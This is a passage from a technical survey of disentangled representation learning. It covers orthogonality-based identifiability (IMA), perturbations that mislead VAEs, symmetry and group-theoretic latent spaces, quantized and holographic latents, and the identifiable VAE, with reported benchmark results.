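Simon and colleagues credit Gresele and colleagues with turning orthogonality into a general principle in 2021, called independent mechanism analysis (IMA). The idea comes from causality research, which commonly assumes that a system's separate mechanisms don't influence or inform one another. In IMA, each latent variable is a mechanism, and its column of the decoder's Jacobian describes its effect on the data. IMA requires these columns to be orthogonal, which constrains the decoder rather than the distribution of the latent variables.

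The departure from orthogonality has a simple measure, the IMA contrast:

C = Σ ln ‖Jᵢ‖ − ln |J|

Here ‖Jᵢ‖ is the length of column i, and |J| is the volume of the possibly slanted box whose edges are the columns. Multiplying the lengths gives the volume of a right-angled box with the same edge lengths. The two volumes are equal, and C is zero, only if the columns are orthogonal. Otherwise C is positive. Reordering the latent variables or changing their units does not affect C.

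If JᵀJ, the matrix of the columns' inner products with themselves and each other, is [[7, 3], [3, 7]], the contrast is ½ ln 49 − ½ ln 40, which is again 0.10. In a linear model with a standard normal prior, the posterior precision matrix is I + JᵀJ/σ², where I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the pixel noise. When σ² is very small, I is negligible and σ² cancels out of the ratio of determinants, so the loss from using a diagonal posterior is the IMA contrast.

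*Embrace the Gap* (2022) connects the VAE objective to IMA in this nearly noiseless regime. According to Simon and colleagues, the diagonal posterior makes the rows of the encoder's Jacobian orthogonal. When there is little noise, the decoder approximately inverts the encoder, so the columns of the decoder's Jacobian become orthogonal too. Simon and colleagues credit Allen's 2024 proof with establishing the link between the diagonal posterior and orthogonality.

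### When orthogonal effects determine the factors

A preference for orthogonality would be of limited use if many sets of latent variables had orthogonal effects, and more than one set can. In the earlier example of a ball on a field, distance and angle have perpendicular effects, just as x and y do. Simon and colleagues therefore combine orthogonality with a condition on which values can occur together.

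Their first assumption has two parts. First, the columns of the decoder's Jacobian must be orthogonal everywhere. Second, if two decoders in the allowed class produce the same data, any rotation between their Jacobians' columns must appear when only one latent variable changes at a time. Suppose the two sets of columns differ by a rotation of angle u₁ × u₂. Starting from u₁ = u₂ = 0, changing either variable alone produces no rotation, but changing both does, so the second part excludes such pairs.

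The second assumption is that every combination of values can occur. More exactly, after stretching or squeezing each axis separately, the possible latent vectors must fill a cube. The variables may still be correlated. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature even though a heated room on a mountain is possible.

They prove two propositions, both of which identify the factors up to reordering and separate rescaling:

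- If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the first assumption is sufficient, together with a condition on how the decoder behaves at the extremes of each factor.
- If the factors depend on one another, both assumptions together are sufficient.

The proof of the second proposition compares two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data.

1. The map from one model's latent variables to the other's has a Jacobian that combines a separate rescaling of each axis, a rotation or reflection R, and another separate rescaling.
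2. Both sets of variables fill a cube. A smooth invertible map from one cube to another takes faces to faces and edges to edges.
3. Along an edge, this forces R to be a mere reordering of the axes, possibly with some of them reversed. R changes smoothly and cannot jump from one ordering to another, so it is constant along the edge.
4. At a corner, R is therefore constant in the direction of every edge. By the second part of the first assumption, it doesn't change in any other direction either. The functions are also smooth enough (real-analytic) that their behavior around one corner determines them everywhere, so R is the same reordering throughout.

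This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which allows any decoder. In the linear example, the two columns are perpendicular and have squared lengths of 9 and 3. After a 45-degree rotation they meet at 60 degrees, so the first assumption excludes the rotated model. If the columns had equal lengths, they would stay perpendicular, but the rotation would turn a square of possible values into a diamond, which the second assumption excludes. The scrambled models in the theorem still fit the data perfectly, but the two assumptions exclude them.

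The second part of the first assumption is the weak point. It compares pairs of models, so nobody can check it from one decoder, and it rules out exactly the rival models that step 4 would not otherwise exclude. Simon and colleagues justify it by arguing that an effect produced only by several factors jointly would be a mechanism that belongs to none of them.

### What 720 flows showed

Simon and colleagues tested the propositions on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The factors were either independent or strongly dependent, and the true decoder either preserved all angles or only kept its columns orthogonal. For each of these twelve cases, they trained 30 normalizing flows with the IMA contrast as a penalty and 30 without it, 720 models in all.

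Every model fitted the data about equally well. The flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it did much better and often recovered them almost perfectly. Performance was about as good with dependent factors as with independent ones, which supports the claim that statistical independence isn't essential.

Recovery was worse with nine factors. Simon and colleagues attribute most failures to training runs in which the latent space folded over itself. To prevent this, they added a loss that keeps points near the boundary within the expected range, which requires some prior knowledge of that range. The penalty itself only makes the columns orthogonal. The data were constructed to satisfy the assumptions, so the experiment supports the mathematics and shows that training can find the right solution, but it provides no evidence that photographs do satisfy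 them.

### Do real factors have orthogonal effects?

Some factors in standard benchmarks clearly have orthogonal effects on the image. In 3D Shapes, for example, the effects of floor color and wall color are orthogonal because the two factors change different pixels.

In other cases, whether two factors have orthogonal effects depends on how they are described. Suppose an image shows a white square on a black background, with one latent variable for the square's size and another for its horizontal position. If position means the location of the center, growth pushes the left and right edges outwards equally, while movement pushes one outwards and the other inwards. The products of the two effects at each edge cancel when summed, so the effects are orthogonal. If position means the location of the top left corner, the effects overlap because growth and movement to the right both move the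 right edge, while growth leaves the left edge fixed. The orthogonal description is therefore the one based on the center, which is probably what most people would choose.

It can also pick out different factors from the ones people would name. People would name lighting and surface brightness separately, but a brighter lamp and a paler object both make the object's pixels lighter. Because these effects overlap, the two factors violate the first assumption, and a method that requires orthogonality would have to find some other pair of variables.

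Simon and colleagues mention hair length and hair color as typical concepts, but changing the hair color of a bald head has no effect, so the decoder is no longer invertible. The three shapes in dSprites are discrete, while the propositions require continuous factors. A hue that covers the whole color wheel forms a loop, and stretching an axis cannot turn a loop into the side of a cube.

Simon and colleagues respond that the first assumption defines a meaningful factor and is not something to verify in a data set. This is consistent, but it means the propositions identify the factors a person has in mind only if those factors fit the definition. Simon and colleagues describe the second assumption as a property of the data. If two things never vary separately in the data, no method could tell them apart without further supervision.

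Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, objects to requiring a single invertible map between latent variables and data, and proposes defining factors locally, as curves through one data point that become straight lines in the representation. The method uses the curvature of the data's log-density, with a correction for the geometry of the representation, to find directions at that point that satisfy a necessary condition for independence. It recovered the true sources in controlled tests on several curved spaces, but a direction that is meaningful at one photograph may have no counterpart at another.

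### Small changes that mislead a VAE

If VAEs follow the directions along which images vary most, they should fail when those directions don't match the factors. Zietlow and colleagues built data sets to test this:

1. They trained several β-VAEs and picked the most entangled and the most disentangled one.
2. They trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, so that the entangled model's latent values became better for reconstruction and the disentangled model's became worse.
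3. They trained new models on the altered images.

The factors behind each image stayed the same, and no pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on 3D Shapes. The control was random noise of the same size. The table gives the average MIG on 3D Shapes over ten seeds.

| Method | Original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
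| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The β-VAE's score fell almost to 0.06, the score of a plain autoencoder on the original images. SlowVAE, which learns from image sequences and has an identifiability proof, also failed, so it apparently relied on the same shortcut in practice. The patterns did not affect PCL, which also learns from sequences but isn't a VAE. On dSprites the altered images lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone lowered it to 0.14, so that result is less clear.

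Retuning the methods helped only when the penalty was much stronger, and mostly by shutting down latent variables that the model needed. The high scores on the original benchmarks therefore depend on a fortunate match between the factors and the local variance of the images. Zietlow and colleagues had to search for patterns that break this match, so their experiment doesn't show that the match is rare, and they leave open whether real data have it.

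### Color in models trained on photographs

Color is a good test case for natural images because its main axes are known. The red, green and blue values in photographs are strongly correlated, and removing the correlations gives one axis for brightness and two for opponent colors, roughly red against green and blue against yellow. In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for these axes in the VAEs of five text-to-image models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, SD3, FLUX and FLUX.2. These VAEs turn an image into a small grid with 4 to 32 numbers, or channels, at each position, and a separate model learns to generate such grids.

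Santamaria and colleagues approximated each encoder by a matrix and calculated which image patterns affect its output most strongly. In all five models, the strongest patterns included black-and-white ones and two opponent-color directions. This shows that the encoders are sensitive to the expected colors, but not that single channels carry them, because rotating the channels would not change the patterns.

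Adding a constant to a single channel changed the image's color consistently, but usually along a mixture of color directions, and several channels could have similar effects. Larger changes also began to alter edges and textures. The color axes matched individual channels only in small, three-channel models that Santamaria and colleagues trained from scratch. In those models, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opponent colors.

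A plain three-channel autoencoder aligned its channels in the same way, although it has no posterior. Rolínek and colleagues' account does not explain this, so something else in the data, the network or the training must also favor these axes. The VAEs in large image generators are close to plain autoencoders, with a β of around one millionth. In the linear model, the penalty for a rotation is proportional to β, so the diagonal posterior would have almost no effect on alignment at such a setting. This may explain why the channels in these VAEs stay mixed.

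Mixed channels can still provide good control. Santamaria and colleagues measured how each channel changes an object's color, combined the measurements into one brightness direction and two opponent-color directions, and trained a small network to choose how far to move along each. On prompts that specify a color by its numerical code, this raised FLUX's accuracy from 5.9% to 81.2% on one set of colors, compared with 52.0% for NumColor, a rival method. On another set, NumColor was more accurate, at 48.0% compared with 43.2%. Large corrections can distort the object because the color directions are not fully separate from the image's structure.

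### Penalizing overlap directly

Rolínek and colleagues found it unsatisfying that VAEs promote orthogonality only indirectly. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) add the IMA contrast, weighted by λ, to the loss of a normalizing flow and call the result an entropy-ordered flow. Computing every column of the Jacobian would be too slow for images, so they pick one column at random for each image and scale up its contribution. This estimate is correct on average, and a training step takes about 2.5 times as long as for an ordinary flow.

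They trained on photographs of celebrities, reduced to 28 × 28 pixels, and counted how many latent variables reappeared when they retrained with another random seed. They considered a variable stable if the average squared cosine between its effects on the pixels in the two runs was at least 0.5, where 1 means the same direction.

| Model | Stable variables |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flow (λ = 0) | 0 |
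| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 0.1 | 25 |
| Entropy-ordered flow, λ = 1 | 121 |
| FactorVAE | 16 |
| β-VAE | 10 |

With longer training, the flow with λ = 1 reached 154. Some of its variables affect the whole face, such as head pose, and others affect only a few pixels, such as the direction of the gaze. When Galperin and Köthe shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the flow still learned matching variables, including the one for gaze. The network can't have relied on the arrangement of neighboring pixels, so the local variables must come from the data and the penalty.

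A variable can be stable without being interpretable. By the same count, PCA has about 650 stable variables, few of which would mean anything to a person. The flow also has 2,352 latent variables, while the VAEs had only 32 and so could never have reached 121. However, Galperin and Köthe report that VAEs learn at most about 20 meaningful variables, no matter how many latent variables they have.

The penalty did not reduce performance at moderate strength. Among the settings tested, λ = 1 gave the highest probability to photographs held out from training, and even λ = 0.01 removed most of the overlap between columns without harming sample quality. At λ = 10, the flow became more like PCA, and its held-out probability, sample quality and number of stable variables all got worse. Because flows are invertible, they also avoid the loss of detail that a high β causes.

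The gains in stability don't reliably improve the usual disentanglement scores. On 3D Shapes, the flow with λ = 1 had a higher DCI than β-TCVAE (0.52 against 0.42) but a lower MIG (0.15 against 0.31), and on dSprites it scored lower on both. Setting λ to 0.1 made the variables less repeatable but raised the dSprites MIG to 0.26, equal to β-TCVAE's, and the variables also matched labeled attributes of the faces in the photographs better than with λ = 1.

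## Can symmetry and other constraints built into the architecture make latent variables interpretable?

Orthogonality constrains the effects of small changes to the latent variables around one image at a time. A different constraint requires the latent variables to change in a way that matches whole transformations of a scene, such as moving or rotating an object. It uses group theory, in which a group is a set of transformations where doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single transformation in the set, and every transformation has an inverse in the set that undoes it.

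*Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022) gives the twists of a Rubik's cube as an example of a group, followed by an example closer to disentanglement. Three tables each hold a cube and a pyramid, all of different sizes and colors. Someone can swap the cubes between tables without moving the pyramids, or vice versa, and the order of the swaps doesn't matter when one involves cubes and the other pyramids. The group of all these rearrangements therefore splits into two subgroups, one for cubes and one for pyramids.

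Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, used such splits to define disentanglement. A representation is disentangled with respect to a particular split if it divides into subspaces, each of which changes under one subgroup and stays the same under all the others. The encoder must also be equivariant, so that transforming the scene and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then transforming the code. In the stricter linear version, every transformation multiplies its subspace by a matrix. If a transformation g has the parts g₁ to gₙ, and the encoder h gives the image x the code (z₁, …, zₙ), then

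h(g·x) = (R₁(g₁)z₁, …, Rₙ(gₙ)zₙ)

where Rᵢ(gᵢ) is the matrix for part i. The definition leaves open how many numbers a subspace has and which way its axes point.

### Why two positions need four numbers

Imagine an object on a 10 by 10 grid with wrap-around edges, so that stepping off the right side brings it back on the left. Horizontal moves form one subgroup and vertical moves the other. For an object in column x and row y, counted from 0 to 9, a linear disentangled code is

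(cos 36°x, sin 36°x, cos 36°y, sin 36°y)

The first two numbers place the ten columns around a circle, 36 degrees apart, and the last two do the same for the rows. Moving three steps right rotates the first pair by 108 degrees and leaves the second unchanged. An object in column 8 starts at 288 degrees and ends at 396, which is the same as 36 degrees, or column 1, so the wrap-around needs no special rule.

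A single number per axis cannot do this. Suppose one step to the right multiplies the number by a. Ten steps bring the object back to its starting point, so a¹⁰ = 1 and a is either 1 or −1. With a = 1 the number never changes, and with a = −1 it only distinguishes odd columns from even ones. Adding a constant at each step does not help. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) gives a similar proof that two numbers are too few for the whole grid. The proof omits the odd-and-even case, but this makes no practical difference because such a code couldn't locate the object.

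Two numbers are enough if the transformations can act nonlinearly, since a model can store x and y and subtract 10 whenever a move passes the edge. Higgins and colleagues favor the linear version because an agent could use it to learn to predict the effects of moves more efficiently. Changing just one of the linear version's four numbers takes the code off the circle, to a point that matches no column or row. A person can instead read the angle in each plane, so a latent traversal has to follow the circle.

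### Transformations that do not split, and splits nobody wants

Some factors that people name separately, such as rotations about different axes in three dimensions, cannot have separate latent subspaces. If an arrow points straight up, a quarter-turn about the east–west axis lays it along the north–south axis, and a quarter-turn about the north–south axis then leaves it there. In the reverse order, the arrow ends up lying east–west. If each axis of rotation had its own subspace, both orders would give the same code, which would be wrong for at least one of the two results. Higgins and colleagues point out that rotations about all three axes therefore have to share one subspace. The angle of a turntable and the height of a camera can still have separate subspaces, because turning the table and raising the camera give the same picture in either order.

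The opposite problem is that a group may split in too many ways. On the grid, any move can also be made from diagonal steps (one right and one up) and upward steps. A code for that split uses one circle for the column and another for the row minus the column. Diagonal steps change only the first circle and upward steps only the second, so the code meets the definition, yet a move to the right changes both circles. This is another form of the rotated disc model. Higgins and colleagues call splits that mix position with color possible but not natural. They expect agents to find the natural ones by acting in the world, and they leave the method for later work.

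A second gap is that the definition does not require the code to contain any information. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that an encoder giving every image the same code satisfies even the linear version, for every split. In practice the reconstruction term prevents this, so the definition only makes sense together with some measure of how informative the code is.

### What still images leave open

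Caselles-Dupré and colleagues argue that still images alone are not enough to learn a representation of this kind. Their example is an object that can be red, green or blue. In one world, repeated steps along the hue axis take red to green, then blue, then back to red, while in another they take red to blue, then green, then back to red. Both worlds produce the same images, but because the step acts differently, a code that is equivariant in one is not equivariant in the other. The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of values, since ten values can be arranged in a loop in 362,880 different orders. To tell which order is correct, a model needs transitions, each consisting of an image, the action taken and the next image.

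The proof doesn't use any information about how alike two pictures look. On a real grid, an object in column 4 usually overlaps with one in column 5, and VAEs exploit such overlaps. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues themselves trained a variant of CCI-VAE on still images of a moving disc, and it recovered the two coordinates. They needed transitions to learn how moves act on those coordinates, including the jump at the edge. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee, much as Theorem 1 does, but a given model may still find the coordinates in a given set of pictures.

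However, ordinary training does not seem to find the circular code. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave CCI-VAE four latent variables, it used only two. *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (2020) also reports that standard VAEs lack linear disentangled representations even on simple problems. Observing actions isn't sufficient either. When Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained on known actions and let each action's matrix mix all four variables, the model learned a linear code that mixed horizontal and vertical position. They got the two positions into separate planes only by fixing the matrices' block structure in advance.

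### Scoring a code by undoing the transformations

The usual scores are a poor guide here. For the perfect grid code, the two numbers in a plane carry almost the same amount of information about the column (2.52 and 2.32 bits out of 3.32), so MIG is only 0.06. Pérez Rey, Tonnaer and colleagues (2020), in *A Metric for Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, proposed a score that follows the definition instead. If every image comes from one base image by a known transformation, and the code is equivariant, then undoing each transformation in the latent space should bring all the codes to the same point. The score is how far they scatter:

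D = (1/N) Σ ‖R(gₙ)⁻¹h(xₙ) − M‖²

where M is the average of the N codes after undoing, and 0 is the best value. If half the codes on a circle of radius 1 land 18 degrees too far round and half land 18 degrees short, D is about 0.10.

The matrices R are not known for a trained network, so the procedure has to fit them:

1. For one factor, subtract from each code the average over all values of that factor. What remains is mostly the variation that the factor causes.
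2. Use PCA to find the two directions in which this remainder varies most.
3. Try whole numbers from −10 to 10 for how often the code circles this plane during one full turn of the factor, undo the rotations, and keep the number that gives the least scatter.
4. Repeat for the other factors and average.

As a check, Pérez Rey and colleagues scored an ideal four-number code before and after a random linear transformation, and got virtually zero both times. The second score is correct because the definition allows any axes, but after such a transformation each of the four numbers usually depends on both factors. A score near zero therefore means that separate planes exist somewhere in the latent space, but a person who inspects the latent variables one by one may not find them.

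### Latent spaces in the shape of a circle

In *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022) fixed the location of the planes by building them into a model called LSBD-VAE, which has one circle for each cyclic factor. The encoder outputs a point in a plane, and the model divides it by its length to put it on the circle. The model then adds noise through a random walk around the circle instead of the usual normal distribution. For images whose transformations are known, training also uses the scatter D as a loss.

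The tests used images of an arrow, an airplane and a square that wraps around the image edges as it moves. Each set varied two factors, drawn from periodic movement, rotation and hue shift, with 64 steps per factor. A VAE, a β-VAE, FactorVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE all scored badly on D, even where they did well on older metrics. LSBD-VAE did well on the square and the arrow, scoring close to zero with transformation labels for only a few pairs of images. It also beat the other methods on DCI. MIG and SAP scores stayed low, as expected from the grid calculation.

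Making the latent space a circle restricts it to the right kind of loop, but doesn't force the encoder to place positions round the loop in order or at equal distances. In the earlier work by Pérez Rey and colleagues, three runs of the same circular model on the moving square, without labels, distorted the grid of positions to different degrees.

A latent variable with the wrong shape inevitably distorts the factor it encodes. Suppose a model uses one ordinary latent variable for an object's column on a wrap-around grid, and the object moves across the edge from column 9 to column 0. The pictures change smoothly, but the code must get from one end of its range to the other. It either jumps, which gives neighboring pictures distant codes, or passes quickly through values that already represent columns 1 to 8. Conversely, putting a factor such as size on a circle makes the largest object a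 neighbor of the smallest. Users must therefore know in advance which factors are cyclic. Tonnaer and colleagues call their requirement of a known group a relatively strong assumption.

Real data also tend to violate the definition of a group, which requires every transformation to be reversible. Eating an item in a game, for example, cannot be undone. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out that adding a second object to their grid breaks the symmetry near it, because the first object can no longer move freely there. The standard benchmarks also fit badly. A shape in dSprites cannot leave one side of the picture and return on the other, and Tonnaer and colleagues left the usual benchmarks out of their tests because these lack a clear group structure. For two sets of images showing many different objects from all angles, they used a circle to represent the angle and five ordinary latent variables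 to represent the object's identity, and the model still separated the angle well.

### Rewarding transformations that commute

*Towards Building A Group-based Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement Framework* (Tao, Ren and colleagues, 2021) presents Groupified VAE, which needs no transformation labels. For each latent variable, it defines an image transformation that encodes a picture, adds 1 to that variable and decodes the result. The decoder receives the sine and cosine of each variable, scaled so that both repeat when the variable increases by 10. One extra loss applies the transformations for two variables in both orders and penalizes any difference between the resulting pictures. Another moves a variable one step forward and then nine more, and penalizes any difference between the resulting picture and the original.

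Tao and colleagues trained 1,800 models, half of them with the extra losses, on five data sets. The table gives scores averaged over random seeds and settings.

| Base method | DCI on dSprites, original | With group losses | MIG on 3D Shapes, original | With group losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| AnnealedVAE | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| FactorVAE | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
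| β-TCVAE | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The plain β-VAE gained most. Scores also usually varied less between runs, which matters because ordinary VAEs depend strongly on the random seed. But several gains were smaller than the spread between runs, and the DCI score for β-TCVAE on dSprites barely changed.

In a separate test with AnnealedVAE on dSprites, the loss on order alone raised DCI from 0.27 to 0.34, the cyclic loss alone raised it only to 0.28, and the two together raised it to 0.38. The cyclic loss probably helped less because size and position in dSprites are not cyclic. Requiring transformations to commute can't identify the factors, though. In the disc example, raising u₁ and then u₂ gives the same disc as raising u₂ and then u₁, although each changes both size and hue. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve the identifiability problem. From plots of the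 latent space, they conclude that the losses mainly stop it from collapsing or bending, which presumably helps the VAE's own tendency to separate factors.

### Learning the transformations themselves

Rotations by any angle form a continuous group, or Lie group, and one small matrix called a generator describes the whole family. For rotations of a plane, the generator is A = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. The matrix exponential

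exp(tA) = I + tA + (tA)²/2 + …

is then the rotation by t radians. A network can learn the entries of A as it learns any other weights, so nobody has to specify the transformation beforehand. If two generators satisfy AB = BA, the transformations they produce commute.

Jung, Jeong and Kim (2024), in *CFASL*, applied this idea to random pairs of unlabeled images. Their model keeps a codebook of generators divided into sections, ideally one per factor. For each pair, it predicts which sections are involved and how strongly, multiplies the resulting matrices together, and trains the product to turn the first image's code into the second's. This alone is a weak constraint, because for any two nonzero vectors, some invertible matrix maps one to the other. The remaining losses add stronger constraints. They train generators in the same section to move the code in parallel directions, generators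 in different sections to move it in perpendicular directions, and each generator to change only one latent variable.

Over ten seeds on dSprites, CFASL reached a MIG of 0.34 and a DCI of 0.47, compared with 0.26 and 0.35 for the best ordinary VAE variants. On images of cars, its lead over β-TCVAE was within the spread (0.19 against 0.17 for MIG). On smallNORB, which contains grayscale photographs of toys, FactorVAE had a slightly higher MIG and several methods had a higher DCI. Jung and colleagues also retested groupified VAE, which scored a MIG of 0.21 on dSprites, no better than the 0.24 of a plain β-TCVAE. Requiring one latent variable per push also rules out what the grid example needed. Orientation in dSprites covers a full circle, so a single number cannot represent it without a jump.

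Discovering an unknown group is more ambitious, and there are more ways to go wrong. In Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues (2024), *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery*, an autoencoder and a set of generators train against a discriminator, a network that tries to tell transformed codes from untouched ones. A transformation that leaves the distribution of codes unchanged counts as a symmetry. Yang and colleagues found two ways in which this fails:

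- If the codes collapse onto a line, a complicated-looking matrix can leave every point where it was, so the model reports a symmetry that does nothing.
- If the codes form a circle whose center is away from the origin, rotating them about the origin moves the circle, so the model misses a symmetry that exists.

They prevent the first by forcing the encoder's outputs to differ from one another, and the second by centering each batch. A harder problem is that preserving a distribution is a weak constraint. Every rotation of a round normal distribution preserves it, including rotations that mix size with hue. For scenes with several independent parts, Yang and colleagues let the user specify the split into subspaces. Their theorem that the method can represent nonlinear symmetries also assumes that every transformation except "do nothing" changes every data point. A square violates this assumption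 because it looks the same after a quarter-turn.

*Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) describes an earlier method that learns a group without knowing it beforehand. When Tonnaer and colleagues tried it on their five data sets, it did fairly well on three and badly on the moving square and the arrow. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) presents a more recent model that learns which latent components should transform and which should stay fixed, so nobody has to divide them by hand. *MIRROR* (2026) looks for symmetries in recordings of robots. It first trains an ordinary autoencoder and freezes it, then learns the symmetry from the compact codes, which takes less computation than working from pixels. However, the matrices that act on the codes are fixed in advance. *LieAugmenter* (2025) notes that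 some methods that separate an unknown group's effects in the latent space are not designed to give an interpretable description of the group.

### A flow with labeled generators

Most of these models are VAEs, which already produce blurry images. *DECAFS* (Jain, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) attaches learned generators to a normalizing flow instead. It first trains the flow as usual. A second network then takes the desired factor values, turns each value cᵢ into a coordinate tᵢ, and computes exp(t₁A₁ + … + tₖAₖ), with one generator Aᵢ per factor. The network combines the result with a "coupled" part that depends on all the factors and on random noise, because some properties cannot change separately. In drug design, for example, lowering a molecule's toxicity generally affects its biological activity too. Adversarial training makes the network's output resemble the flow's latent vectors,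 and the flow turns that output into an image or a molecule.

The new model generated better handwritten digits than the flow alone, with an FID of 10.80 compared with 16.88, and used about 10% more parameters. However, it also receives the digit's label, which the plain flow does not, and this could account for some of the improvement. An earlier diffusion model had reached 3.67.

On dSprites, Jain and colleagues report perfect DCI and FactorVAE scores and a MIG of 0.78, far above the VAEs and GANs they list. The comparison is weak evidence of disentanglement because their model takes every factor as an input with its own generator, while the others had to discover the factors. The more useful evidence is that the controls work. Changing one coordinate changed shape, size or position smoothly, with some unwanted variation for orientation. With drug-like molecules, the model moved a chosen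 property to its target and shifted the others only slightly.

### Latent variables with only a few values

An architecture can also limit each latent variable to a few values. Hsu and colleagues, who proposed the InfoMEC scores, took this approach in the quantized-latent autoencoder (QLAE). Each variable has its own short list of numbers, learned during training, and the model rounds the encoder's output to the nearest number on the list. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, keeps the networks simple. The hope is that an encoder with so few values to use will give each one a consistent meaning.

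Rounding removes the freedom to rotate the latent variables. Suppose size and hue each take the values −1, 0 and 1, giving nine combinations. After the 45-degree rotation, u₁ and u₂ each take five different values (−1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41), so three allowed values per variable are too few. But the nine combinations can still swap codes in any way, and most swaps produce meaningless variables. Only the pressure towards simple networks discourages these swaps, since arbitrary codes require a more complicated decoder.

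Velasquez Olivera and colleagues compared QLAE with other methods, including their own, which uses holographic reduced representations (HRR). The averages below cover four data sets and five seeds.

| Method | Modularity (InfoM) | Explicitness (InfoE) | Compactness (InfoC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| QLAE | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
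| HRR | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

The three discrete methods preserved much more information about the factors in an easily readable form than the two VAEs with a reweighted KL term, and were at least as modular. VQ-VAE, in which all positions share one codebook of vectors, was about as modular as the β-VAE. This suggests that QLAE's separate lists matter more than discreteness itself. However, VQ-VAE scored slightly higher than QLAE on DCI disentanglement (0.62 against 0.59), which contradicts that interpretation.

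### Factors tied to symbols

The HRR model stores an image as a sum of pairs. Each pair joins a symbol vector, which plays the part of a label such as "wall color", to a value vector, which plays the part of "blue". The joining operation, circular convolution, multiplies the entries of the two vectors and adds them up along a loop:

(s ⊗ v)ₖ = Σⱼ sⱼ vₖ₋ⱼ

with positions that run past the end starting again at the beginning. The result resembles neither vector, but an approximate inverse of the symbol recovers a noisy copy of the value. The symbols are random and never change, and nobody tells the model what they stand for. An image passes through the model as follows:

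1. The encoder outputs one long vector.
2. For each of the m symbols, the model applies the inverse and gets a noisy value vector.
3. A small network reduces the noise, and the model replaces the result with the nearest entry in a learned codebook.
4. The model joins each cleaned value to its symbol again and adds up the pairs, and the decoder turns the sum into an image.

Each additional pair adds noise when the model retrieves any of the others. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues calculate that, with m pairs, the noise in each of the d dimensions is m times as strong as the signal, so the pairs together can carry at most (md/2) ln(1 + 1/m) nats. With nine pairs, this maximum is already 95% of d/2, the limit it approaches as m grows, so further pairs would mostly divide the same capacity into smaller shares. The researchers used one and a half times as many pairs as there were factors, which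 requires knowing roughly how many factors to expect.

Velasquez Olivera and colleagues also prove that, for a given image, the retrieved values become nearly independent as d grows, and they offer this as a partial explanation for why factors separate. The result concerns the noise in the retrieved values and doesn't prevent the encoder from storing one mixture of size and hue under one symbol and another mixture under a second. They leave a formal link to identifiability for future work. On MPI3D, QLAE was the more modular of the two (0.56 against 0.51).

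A clearer advantage is resistance to errors. When Velasquez Olivera and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the latent representation, the HRR model and VQ-VAE reconstructed images much better than the other methods, with the HRR model slightly ahead. VQ-VAE training can spread the codebook entries apart, so that moderate noise does not turn one entry into another.

Discrete codes also change how a person can use the model. There is no smooth path between two codebook entries, so a slider makes no sense, and the natural edit is to copy one value from another image. In the examples that Velasquez Olivera and colleagues show, most such swaps in the HRR model changed only one factor, while swaps in QLAE sometimes also rotated the object. For each method they chose the run with the highest InfoM, which requires factor labels to compute, so a typical run may give less tidy edits.

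## How much do labels, paired examples or known actions help?

Besides restricting the architecture, researchers can exclude unwanted solutions by giving the model a little information that is not in the images, and this information doesn't have to describe the factors. Suppose two machines print the discs from the earlier example, and every picture comes with the number of its machine. On machine 1, size and hue both have a variance of 1. On machine 2, hue still has a variance of 1, but size has a variance of 4. The 45-degree mixtures u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated on machine 1, but on machine 2 their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A model whose latent variables must be independent on each machine can therefore use size and hue but not the mixtures, even though nobody has labeled the size or hue of any disc.

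### A prior that depends on something observed

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues built this idea into the identifiable VAE (iVAE) in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. The extra observation u can be a class label, a time or almost anything else recorded with the data. The encoder receives u along with the image, and the prior becomes

p(z|u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u))

The functions Tᵢⱼ describe the shape of each latent variable's distribution, and a network or table computes their weights λᵢⱼ from u. Qᵢ is a fixed factor, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A normal distribution whose mean and variance both depend on u has k = 2 functions per variable, z and z². The latent variables are independent given u but may be dependent over the whole data set.

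The main theorem requires a decoder that never maps two latent vectors to the same output. It also requires nk + 1 values of u at which the weights differ in sufficiently varied ways, where n is the number of latent variables and k is the number of weights for each one. For normal distributions k is 2, so two latent variables require five values of u and ten require 21. If these requirements and some smoothness conditions are met, the data determine the latent variables up to reordering and a separate transformation of each one.

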